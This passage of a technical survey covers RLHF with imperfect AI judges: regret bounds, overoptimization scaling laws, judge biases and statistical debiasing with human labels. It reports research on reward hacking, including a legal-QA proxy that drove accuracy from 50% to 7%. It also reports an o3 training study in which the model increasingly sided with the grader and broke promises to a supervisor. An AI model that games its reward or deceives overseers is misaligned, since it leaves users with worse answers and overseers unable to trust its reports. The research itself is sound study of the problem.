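| 500 | 0.0004% | 7.6% | 50 | 0.85 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 89% | 992 | 13.5 nats |

Raising the cap from 200 to 1,000 makes the capped responses 25 times rarer under the reference policy but nearly 700 times more common under π_J. Their weight grows like exp(ηB), where B is now the range after clipping, while their probability under π_ref falls only like 1/B². Clipping therefore removes the infinity but leaves the exponential constants, which are exp(ηB) in the bound for a small average error and 1/κ wherever the learner has to infer rewards from comparisons. Mroueh's comparison of best-of-N with a KL budget, for rewards between −M and M, contains a similar factor, exp(2Mη).

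The first of these constants depends only on the product ηB, so lowering the cap should work much like strengthening the penalty. This fits an experiment in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), where raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the judge's reward and improved the win rate, and a lower ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. At η = 50, bringing ηB down to 5 would mean clipping the judge's rewards to a range of 0.1, and a good answer and an excellent one would then get the same reward if both lie above the cap.

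Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping the reward leaves the agent no reason to care about the largest gains and losses. For a chat model, a floor on the reward would make a dangerous answer count the same as a useless one. A bounded human reward does not rule out disaster either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes a bounded reward and still proves that a capable enough optimizer of a misspecified objective can do far worse than random behavior.

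## Do the experiments measure human preferences, and do real judges meet the assumptions?

Every bound on human regret so far contains some measure of the judge's error, and applying the bound to a real judge requires estimating that error. The experiments published with the regret theorems mostly test instead whether an algorithm learns its oracle's preferences as fast as the theory predicts, which can be tested with any oracle.

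### Who answers the comparisons, and who scores the result

Wu and colleagues simulate all their data, using random vectors as prompts, six fixed responses and a linear function as the true reward. The same function generates the comparisons and defines the regret, so their curves show judge regret. Kang's simulation and the one by Wang, Hong and Wang are of the same kind.

Bai and colleagues train real language models. In each of three iterations, the model writes a new response to each prompt, and PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, ranks it together with two responses from an existing dataset. The best and worst of the three form the training comparison. The main scores come from two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, in which another language model is the judge. The experiment therefore measures whether training on one judge's rankings improves scores from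 a different judge. This is a better test than scoring with PairRM again, but no person takes part.

Their results also suggest that comparisons between models depend on the scorer. Between the second and third iterations, one model's plain win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.6% to 23.6%, while its responses grew 5% longer. After a correction for length, its win rate fell from 27.2% to 26.9%. They suspect that the exploration bonus lengthened the responses, since a longer response is more likely to be new. Their best 8-billion-parameter model beats Llama-3-70B-Instruct on length-corrected win rate, 35.5% to 33.2%, but loses to it on MT-Bench, 8.3 to 9.0.

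In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) build a preference model from open datasets and use it instead of people to supply the labels, because open-source groups with limited resources usually can't get online human feedback. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which frames RLHF as the KL-regularized bandit problem described here, reports that its algorithms outperform two established methods, DPO and RSO. Such a comparison can show which of two policies is better, but not how far the better one still is from π_H.

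### Overoptimization curves

A separate line of experiments does try to measure the gap between a judge and the standard it is supposed to represent. It goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how far one can optimize a reward model before the results get worse. Since this would have taken too many human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called it the gold standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's gold score.

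With d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref), two formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the penalty weight. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000.

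A KL penalty did not help much in their experiments. It raised the proxy score for a given KL divergence, but the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also note that the fall in the gold score rules out errors that are normally distributed and independent of quality, for the reason given in the last section.

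The gold model is the oracle here, because it supplies the labels and scores the result. The curves show what happens when a policy optimizes a frozen, imperfect estimate of the oracle's reward, r_t, not what happens when the oracle itself is biased. The gold model can stand for people and the proxy for the judge, but only by analogy, because all of the proxy's errors come from limited data or capacity. A real judge may also err because it learned from people with different tastes or from another model.

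Later studies still used a stand-in for human judges, but a different one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study a model with normally distributed rewards. They prove that the gain achievable with M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most of order √(min(log M, K)), and that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves this order. Increasing K beyond about log M nats gains nothing. More data also has strongly diminishing returns, since going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 11%.

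Aouad and colleagues use a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explains 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold score and log M explains 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Growth like √M explains only 80%, which clearly rules it out. Their experiment only selects or reweights responses from a fixed model, and they leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

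*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the theorems' setting, because its judges label new responses throughout training. The task is creative writing. A 32-billion-parameter model stands in for people. It was fine-tuned on pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes treated as the better one. This model labels story pairs to train smaller judges, and each smaller judge is then used to train a policy by online DPO. Some judges answer immediately and others reason first.

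At every size, judges that reason agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than judges that answer immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge that answers immediately produced the better policy according to the gold model. Its average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, or about a 67% win rate. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. But higher agreement also went with a worse policy when a single judge was saved at different stages of training. It agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

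So a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't reliably predict how good a policy it will produce, as one would expect from the coverage results. It is unclear whether people would rank these policies the same way. Raychev and colleagues asked another large model to compare the best outputs of the two kinds of judge in two of the eight settings. It preferred the immediate-answer side in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with chance.

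### From an agreement rate to δ

The gold model in the story experiment agrees with the vote-based labels on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs, with a sampling error of about ±2.5 percentage points. Converting this rate into δ is harder.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each label is the choice of one reader picked at random, although votes actually pool many readers. On any pair, the gap between the judge's and the readers' preference probabilities is at most the probability that the judge and a reader disagree, so the average gap is at most 0.21. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same pair, the average gap is exactly 0.21. If the judge's answers are random too, the gap can be zero. For example, if the judge and the readers each prefer the better story 88% of the time, the gap is zero, but they agree on only 79% of comparisons.

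As an illustration, suppose the gap is 0.21 on every pair, so δ = 0.21. This is generous to the judge, because δ is the largest gap on any pair, and a judge with fixed answers has a gap close to 1 on any pair where nearly everyone disagrees with it.

| Bound from the earlier sections | Value for δ = 0.21 |
|---|---|
| Permanent loss, rewards between 0 and 1, η = 2 | 0.29 |
| Permanent loss, rewards between 0 and 1, η = 50 | 1.07 |
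| Permanent loss, rewards differing by up to 5, η = 50 | 32 |
| Extra Nash regret per round, no KL penalty | 0.21 |
| Corruption budget ω over 10,000 rounds | 2,100 |

None of these values is reassuring. In the earlier two-response example with η = 2, training gained at most 0.217, so a loss of 0.29 could more than cancel the gain. The second and third values exceed the reward range. The win-rate bound is still somewhat informative, since a policy that no rival beats according to the judge must win at least 29% of comparisons against any rival according to people. The corruption budget is 21 times √T.

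An agreement rate can also make a judge look worse than it is. In some experiments, Aouad and colleagues used noisy labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry model using the gold reward. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% contradicted the gold model's ranking, so a judge that always picked the response with the higher gold reward would agree with only 66.4% of them. For this reason, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, advise comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. The votes on the Reddit stories give only one ordering per pair, so they can't show how often two readers would agree, or whether 79% agreement is close to perfect or fairly poor.

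With a KL penalty, a judge that ranks responses perfectly can still cause high regret. Suppose people's rewards for two responses are 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge always picks the first. Its 100% win rate exceeds the 73% limit for rewards between 0 and 1, so this judge violates the assumptions of the regret theorems. The learner's best fit to the labels is to assign rewards of 1 and 0. With η = 2 and equal reference probabilities, it then gives the first response 88% of the time, whereas π_H gives it 60% of the time. The loss is 0.098 per round, ten times that of the untrained reference policy. This problem could easily arise in practice, because a judge that outputs its most likely verdict always picks the same response in a pair like this.

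### Errors that recur

An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose readers prefer the longer of two stories half the time, and a judge contradicts them on 21% of pairs, always in favor of the longer story. The judge then picks the longer story 71% of the time. If the learner's reward depended only on length, it would be 0.9 points higher for the longer story, and at η = 2 a policy that started with equal numbers of long and short stories would end up writing long ones 86% of the time. A judge with the same agreement rate but errors unrelated to length would not cause this shift.

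Evidence suggests that many of the errors language-model judges make are systematic. Kleinkop and colleagues cite earlier work documenting that judges are sensitive to the order of the responses, favor long or fluent ones, and prefer text from their own model family. Choosing a more capable judge does not by itself remove these biases.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with. It violates the assumption that the probabilities that a beats b and that b beats a add up to one. Showing the responses in random order restores this property. Raychev and colleagues have the judge compare each pair in both orders and drop pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. Neither method helps with length bias, because a long response is long in either position. A judge's preference for responses from its own model family may be harder to detect. In the story experiment, the policies, the judges and the gold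 model all come from the Qwen3 family, so the gold score might not reveal a bias they share.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, tested whether formatting alone changes a judge's scores. They had a language model reword and reformat responses while keeping the content nearly the same, and gave both versions to four judges. The scores generally changed by a fairly large amount, and much more for some judges than others. Feuer et al. propose shrinking the scores and adding noise until such changes stay below a chosen limit with high probability. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The guarantee covers only consistency, so a judge can give every version of a response the same score and still disagree with people about it.

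Comparisons of single responses miss some failures. In one of the story experiments, 94% of the policy's outputs opened with the same line at the point where the gold model rated the policy highest. Each story can win its own comparison, but a reader who saw several would probably object to the repetition.

### Does the error stay fixed while the policy changes?

Converting judge regret to human regret requires g, the judge's error on each response, to stay fixed during training. The conversion still holds if the average error over the policy's own responses changes. That average usually gets worse, as it did in the earlier example of a rare, overrated response.

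Kleinkop and colleagues use "judge drift" to mean that a judge agrees less with people as the cases change, even if the judge itself stays the same. This can happen with a fixed g. In the example with the rare response, the average human reward rose and then fell as the KL penalty weakened, although the judge never changed. So the rise and fall in the overoptimization curves is not evidence that the judge's error on any given response has changed.

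The story experiments follow both scores through training. The gold rating fell from its peak to the end of the run by an average of 60 Elo points with judges that answer immediately and 130 points with judges that reason. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the largest policy peaked after about 130 of 460 steps, while the two smallest peaked near the end. Gao and colleagues found that policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The two findings are compatible if larger policies reach that divergence in fewer steps.

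In these runs, weaker regularization raised the peak gold rating from 357 Elo points at η = 10 to 1,122 at η = 500. This seems to conflict with the reward-shaping experiment in the last section, where a stronger penalty improved the win rate. The policy here may not have moved far enough for a weak penalty to do harm, since the recorded KL divergence was only about 0.9 even at η = 500. Raychev and colleagues smoothed these records and caution against reading a safe limit from them.

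In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) use an answer key as the true standard instead of another model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy reward that counts citations, legal jargon and words, and ignores whether the answer is right. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 11%. The reward kept increasing with length beyond the 256-token limit, so responses reached the limit before giving the answer at the end.

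The logged "true reward" hardly moved, falling from about 0.10 to 0.04 going by the accuracy figures. It gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so the untrained model, which was right about as often as wrong, already scored close to zero. Someone who watched only this curve could have missed the collapse. The proxy was deliberately crude, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary judges, but the proxy's error on each response never changed.

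A judge's error on a given response can change if developers retrain or replace the judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that when evaluators and policies adapt to each other over several rounds, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Kleinkop and colleagues found, however, that repeatedly rewriting a judge's prompt using human annotations could restore its accuracy after the mix of cases shifted, although no method or schedule worked best everywhere. In either case, only the corruption bounds still apply.

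### Training that favors the grader

Why a policy makes a response likely does not matter in the theory, but it may matter with a language model, which can form beliefs about who is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model act on such beliefs. Two copies of a model were fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies follow the preference their documents attribute to the grader, the model sides with the grader.

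They applied this test to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of these opposing parties against each other instead, the model's behavior changed comparatively little over the run.

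The same method gave a starker result for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish the job. Late in the run, the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished. Early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

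The o3 run did not use preference training with a KL penalty, so it does not show how strong the effect would be in online RLHF. If the effect occurs there, it would not increase the permanent loss L on the training prompts, because L already assumes that the learner finds every response the judge overrates. The larger problem is that a regret bound covers only prompts drawn from the training distribution. A model that tries to help users and one that tries to satisfy the grader can have the same judge regret on those prompts, and even the same human regret, but may behave very differently once the model believes that the grader rewards something else or that nobody is grading.

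## How much human feedback restores a guarantee?

No learner can work out a judge's bias from the judge's labels alone, but even a few human labels help. In the earlier example of two possible worlds with identical judge labels, people prefer the first response 73% of the time in one world and 35% in the other. With 25 human comparisons, a learner can tell which world it is in more than 95% of the time. Training a language model takes more labels, because the bias can differ between kinds of prompt and response. Extra judges can't replace the human labels, because averaging several sources does not remove a bias they share. The bounds of Shi and colleagues reflect this limit.

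### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy to the reference policy. A judge compares the two on 100,000 prompts and picks the new policy 62% of the time. On another 1,000 prompts, both the judge and a person choose. The judge picks the new policy on 61% of these prompts and people pick it on 54%. The judge therefore overrates the new policy by about 7 percentage points, and the corrected win rate is 55%. Let Z be 1 when a person picks the new policy and Ẑ be 1 when the judge does. Then

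corrected win rate = average of Ẑ over the N judge-only comparisons + average of (Z − Ẑ) over the n comparisons with both labels.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, as long as both sets of comparisons are random samples from the same source.

Its precision depends on how often the judge and people disagree. If they disagree on 21% of comparisons, the variance per human label is 0.205, compared with 0.248 without the judge, so 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,210. Giving the judge's labels a weight of 0.59 in both averages raises this to about 1,500. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased estimate from such samples beats the optimally weighted one when all labels are yes or no. The judge multiplies the value of the human labels by at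 most

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's.

They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed. This condition applies when a new model is better than its judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the reduction stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge report probabilities helped a little, but did not raise the factor above two for the strongest models.

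Comparisons between two similar policies usually fall outside the theorem, because the win rate is near 50%, which is lower than most judges' rate of agreement with people. The reduction in human labels is still modest. If the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, 85% agreement reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.96, and a factor of ten requires 97.4% agreement.

Many regret theorems assume Bradley-Terry preferences and rewards between 0 and 1, which makes the factor even smaller. Under these assumptions, people pick the better response at most 73% of the time, so at least 79% of the variance in their labels is random and no judge can predict it. The factor is therefore at most 1.27, even for a judge whose reward equals r_H exactly.

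A developer needs human labels to know whether correcting a judge's known weakness, such as a preference for long answers, will help. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that the correction can do harm when people also like longer answers. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, length has a correlation of 0.79 with the human score, and removing its effect made the best summaries harder to find. The correction helped on LLM-Bar, where longer answers do not get better human labels.

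### Correcting the training loss

A training method can use the same subtraction on its loss function. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for DPO, where a policy π implies a reward difference between two responses,

m = (1/η) · [log(π(a¹)/π_ref(a¹)) − log(π(a²)/π_ref(a²))],

and the loss ℓ is −log σ(m) if the label favors a¹ and −log σ(−m) if it favors a². Their debiased loss is

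average of ℓ(judge's label) over N judge-labeled pairs − average of w · [ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(human label)] over n pairs with both labels.

The weight w allows the two sets of pairs to come from different models. It is the probability of the two responses under the model that generated the judge-labeled pairs, divided by their probability under the model that generated the human-labeled pairs. For example, if long answers make up 60% of the responses in the judge-labeled set and 30% in the human-labeled set, a human-labeled pair of two long answers gets a weight of 4. On average, the debiased loss equals the loss we would get if humans labeled all the judge's pairs.

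When the person and the judge agree on a pair, the correction is zero. When they disagree, it is w · m/n, with a sign that pushes m towards the person's choice. Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, this term never levels off, so a very flexible model could keep lowering the loss by making m more and more extreme on the disputed pairs. The theorem's assumption of a bounded reward class prevents this.

Under further assumptions, including Bradley-Terry preferences and realizability, the trained policy falls short of the optimal one in expected human reward by at most order

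(η/p) · [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · ‖ŵ − w‖].

Here v measures the richness of the policy class, ν is the rate at which the judge's labels disagree with people's, and p is a lower bound on both the weights and the probabilities that π_ref assigns to responses.

- The first term shrinks with more judge labels, even if the judge is biased.
- The second shrinks with more human labels, and is smaller when the judge agrees with people more often.
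- The third is the error in estimating the weights. It is zero if the developer knows which models wrote the responses.

A constant bias in the judge increases ν, but if the weights are known, the bound on the loss still tends to zero as n and N grow.

The constants are much less encouraging. Since p must be below the probability of every possible response, the factor 1/p exceeds 10³⁰ for the 100-token response considered earlier. The theorem also applies ν to each pair separately. With rewards between 0 and 1, a judge's label differs from a random person's at least 27% of the time on any pair, so ν can't become small.

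### Dropping the reward model

Debiased IPO, the second method of Xia and colleagues, maximizes the rate at which people prefer the policy's responses to those of π_ref, minus the KL penalty. It does not assume a reward function. Each step has four parts:

1. The current policy and π_ref write new responses, and the judge estimates the policy's win rate.
2. The method computes the gap between the judge's and people's labels on a fixed set of human-labeled pairs. It weights each pair by how likely the current policy and π_ref are to produce it, relative to the model that wrote it.
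3. It subtracts this gap from the judge's win rate.
4. It updates the policy to raise the corrected win rate minus the penalty.

Xia and colleagues prove that the corrected win rate has the lowest possible variance in large samples when judge labels far outnumber human ones. Their proof assumes that the judge's preference probabilities converge to people's, so it doesn't cover a judge with a fixed bias. With such a judge, the estimate is still correct on average if the source of the human-labeled pairs is known, but its variance is no longer the lowest possible.

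Their regret bound makes the same assumption. The shortfall in human win rate against π_ref is at most of order

1/η + √(v/n + v/N) + v/n + v/N + (error in the pair weights) × (error in the judge's probabilities).

The 1/η term appears because training includes a KL penalty that this measure of regret excludes. The last term is a product of two errors, so if each is 0.1, it contributes only 0.01, before constants.

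### What the debiasing experiments show

In most experiments, Xia and colleagues started with trusted labels, flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a judge, and restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. In two other experiments, a different language model supplied the judge's labels. The table gives win rates against a fixed opponent, at a sampling temperature of 0.1 for summaries and dialogue.

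| Experiment | Mixed labels, no correction | Debiased | All labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| DPO, summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| DPO, dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| DPO, dialogue, model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| IPO, film reviews | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| IPO, summaries | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| IPO, dialogue | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |
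| IPO, summaries, model as judge | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

Debiased DPO closed between 60% and 92% of the gap to training on trusted labels. Debiased IPO closed between 21% and 46%, even though it has stronger theory behind it. An offline version of IPO without correction reached 73.1% on summaries, slightly more than debiased IPO.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Random flips favor no kind of response, so most of the experiments test the correction of noise rather than of a bias such as a preference for length. Labels with 40% random flips have a correlation of about 0.2 with the true ones. For estimating a win rate, adding them would help only as much as having 4% more human labels, so the results probably depend mostly on the trusted 20%. The comparisons do not include a policy trained on that 20% alone, which would settle this. Consistent with this explanation, a variant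 of debiased IPO that gives human labels more weight did better in all four experiments.

Only the debiased DPO experiments on summaries and dialogue with random label flips used trusted labels from people. In the other experiments, a language model supplied these labels. Automated evaluators scored the results in all the experiments. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction for image-generating diffusion models matches or exceeds training on human labels alone.

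Human labels collected before training, like the average-error guarantees, give little protection against judge errors on rare responses. If the human-labeled pairs come from π_ref, debiased IPO weights each response by π/π_ref, and n labels give an effective sample size of only about n/C(π), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient. If the labeled set misses a rare response that the judge overrates, the correction does nothing to stop the policy from producing it.

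### Choosing which pairs to label

Labeling carefully chosen pairs can make better use of a small budget, but it can also expose biases that previously canceled out. Du and colleagues analyze this for rewards that are linear in known features. Let X be the difference between the features of the two responses, and e the judge's preference probability minus people's. The bias that pulls the fitted reward away from r_H is the average of e · X over the selected pairs:

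E_selected[e · X] = E_reference[e · X] + E_reference[(w − 1) · e · X],

where w is now how much more often a pair appears in the selected data than in the reference data used to check the judge.

For example, suppose people do not care about length. The judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time on coding prompts and 40% of the time on other prompts. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the judge looks unbiased about length. But if an active learner takes 80% of its pairs from coding prompts, the judge picks the longer answer 56% of the time. A reward fitted to these labels gives long answers an extra 0.24 points. Du and colleagues also note that ordinary calibration, which requires the judge's stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, does not guarantee that the first term is zero.

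Their solution is to fit people's reward and the judge's deviation together. The log-odds of a human choice are X · θ, and those of a judge's choice are X · θ + W · a, where W contains features that describe the judge's deviations. The learner estimates both θ and a. Statisticians measure how precisely data determine a set of parameters with an information matrix. Here its blocks are A for the human reward, D for the judge's deviation, and C for the overlap between them. After allowing for the deviation, the information about the human reward is

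I = A − C · D⁻¹ · Cᵀ.

With one reward feature and one deviation feature, the judge's labels keep a fraction 1 − ρ² of their information, where ρ² measures how closely the two features move together in the selected pairs. Suppose human labels contribute 10 units of information and judge labels 100. If ρ² is 0.9, the total is 20 instead of 110. If the two features always move together, only the human labels' 10 units remain.

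Nuisance-adjusted optimal design chooses pairs to minimize ½ · tr(G · I⁻¹), where the matrix G measures how much an error in each part of the reward affects the policy. If the model of the judge is correct and the number of human labels grows in proportion to the number of judge labels n, the KL-regularized human loss is about this quantity divided by n. Provably, no estimator can do better on the same data in the worst case near the true parameters. This is a large-sample result for the final policy, not a bound on regret during training.

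The guarantee depends on describing the judge's deviations well. In one simulation with 3,840 judge labels and as many human ones, n times the average loss was 0.70 with the correct deviation feature and 27.6 without it. Allowing an unrestricted deviation, which makes the judge's labels useless, gave 4.0, so ignoring the bias was much worse than discarding the judge. In another simulation, the learner estimated the deviation feature from earlier data. With a quarter as many earlier comparisons as current judge labels, the adjusted design did worse than one that ignored the overlap C when choosing pairs. It did better once there were twice as many.

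Du and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. They used 17 judges, 15 combinations of human and judge budgets (32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels), and 15 random splits of the data. The adjusted design had 29.1% lower mean "proxy policy regret" than the design that ignores the overlap, and it did better in 14 of the 15 splits. This proxy measures regret against a reward fitted to a separate set of human votes, because people's true reward is unknown.

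The adjusted design barely improved accuracy on held-out human votes, reaching 58.27% compared with 58.21% for the other design. The budgets also exclude 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels that were used to learn the features, so the result does not mean that 32 human labels are enough. It does suggest that judge labels can help when current human labels are scarce. Updating the reward with only the current human labels gave a proxy regret of 0.018, compared with 0.002 for the adjusted design and 0.005 when the judge labeled randomly chosen pairs.

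### Keeping people as the oracle

A judge can also suggest which responses to show people without supplying any labels. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an online learner that has several imperfect reward models but still uses human preferences as its oracle. A poor reward model can waste some human comparisons, but it cannot change the reward that the learner is estimating.

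The method relies on a link between a policy's loss and how well it covers the human optimum π_H. Let u = π_H/π for each response. Averaged over responses from π, u equals 1. The coverage coefficient of π_H relative to π is 1 + E_π[(u − 1)²], and by the Gibbs identity, η times the human loss of π is E_π[u − 1 − log u]. If rewards lie between 0 and R and both policies stay within a factor e^(ηR) of π_ref, then u is at most x = e^(2ηR). The ratio of (u − 1)² to u − 1 − log u increases with u, so

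coverage coefficient ≤ 1 + η · loss · (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − log x).

A policy with a low human loss therefore produces the responses that π_H favors, and comparing its responses gives the learner useful data. Without a KL penalty, a policy can have a low human loss and never produce the best response, because it can always give one that is only slightly worse.

With R = 1 and a loss of 0.01, the coefficient is at most 1.09 for η = 1. For η = 10 the bound is about 49 million, so the lemma is informative only when the penalty is strong.

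Their algorithm, Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), compares a response from a chosen policy with one from π_ref in each round and asks a person which is better. It spends a fraction α of the rounds on an ordinary online algorithm. In the others, it uses whichever of these candidates has the highest estimated value by human standards:

- the optimal policy for each imperfect reward model, with a bonus for policies it has rarely tried;
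- a policy trained offline on all human comparisons so far, with a cautious estimate of its value.

The second kind of candidate keeps improving as data accumulate, so the reward models' flaws do not limit the learner permanently. Suppose there are M reward models, and the best one's optimal policy has a human loss of Δ per round. Human regret is of order M√T until about round M²/Δ², and of order √T once T is large enough. With four reward models and Δ = 0.05, the first phase lasts about 6,400 rounds, ignoring constants.

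The bound does not depend on the complexity of the policy class, apart from logarithms, but it contains a factor e^(2R), which is 7.4 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. The time needed to reach the √T phase also depends on e^(2ηR), from the lemma. The suggested α is e^(−ηR), which is about 2 × 10⁻²² at η = 50 and R = 1, so the ordinary online algorithm would never run. The √T rate is no longer the best for human labels, since the greedy bound of Wang, Hong and Wang is logarithmic in T and also avoids dependence on the complexity of the class. The main attraction of TPO is probably that it uses good reward models early in training.

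Huang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm that picks candidates by their win rate against the current policy. They trained an 80-million-parameter model to write summaries, with a larger reward model giving feedback in place of people. After three iterations, the trained model won 54.0% of comparisons against one trained without transfer. It won 50.6% against a model that used only the best of the four sources, even though the algorithm did not know in advance which source was best. By the third iteration, the algorithm had mostly returned to ordinary online learning.

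### How regret depends on the number of human labels

The methods need different human data, and their guarantees cover different losses.

| Method | When people label | Human data needed | Human loss that it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased DPO | before training | random pairs that the judge also labels | expected reward of the final policy |
| Debiased IPO | before training; the judge labels new responses during training | the same, with good coverage of the trained policy's responses | win rate of the final policy against π_ref |
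| Nuisance-adjusted design | in one batch, alongside selected judge labels | trusted labels and earlier comparisons with both labels | KL-regularized loss of the final policy |
| TPO | throughout training | one comparison per round | cumulative KL-regularized regret |

Only TPO bounds human regret in the sense of the online theorems, and it requires a human label in every round. A rough calculation shows what a learner might achieve by asking people less often. In the earlier example with two responses and η = 2, people prefer the first response 73% of the time and the permanent loss is 0.128 per round. After n human comparisons, the variance of the estimated reward difference is about 1/(0.197n), so the loss is about 0.53/n per round. The judge's labels don't help here, because there is only one pair to compare.

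| Human labels | Human regret, T = 10,000 | Human regret, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,280 | 128,000 |
| 100 at the start | 53 | 5,300 |
| √t by round t | about 100 | about 1,100 |
| 1% of rounds | about 220 | about 470 |

A fixed number of human labels reduces the loss per round, but regret still grows in proportion to T. If the number of labels grows like √T, so does regret. Labeling a fixed share of rounds makes regret logarithmic, as in the best theorems for a perfect oracle. Over short runs, collecting the labels at the start works better.

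With many prompts, the learner has to estimate more than one number. If the bias can depend on 100 features, the loss after n labels might be about 100 times as large, or 53/n per round. The learner would then need about 400 human labels to match the uncorrected judge and about 5,300 to reduce the loss to 0.01. Both counts assume that the labeled pairs cover the responses the policy learns to produce.
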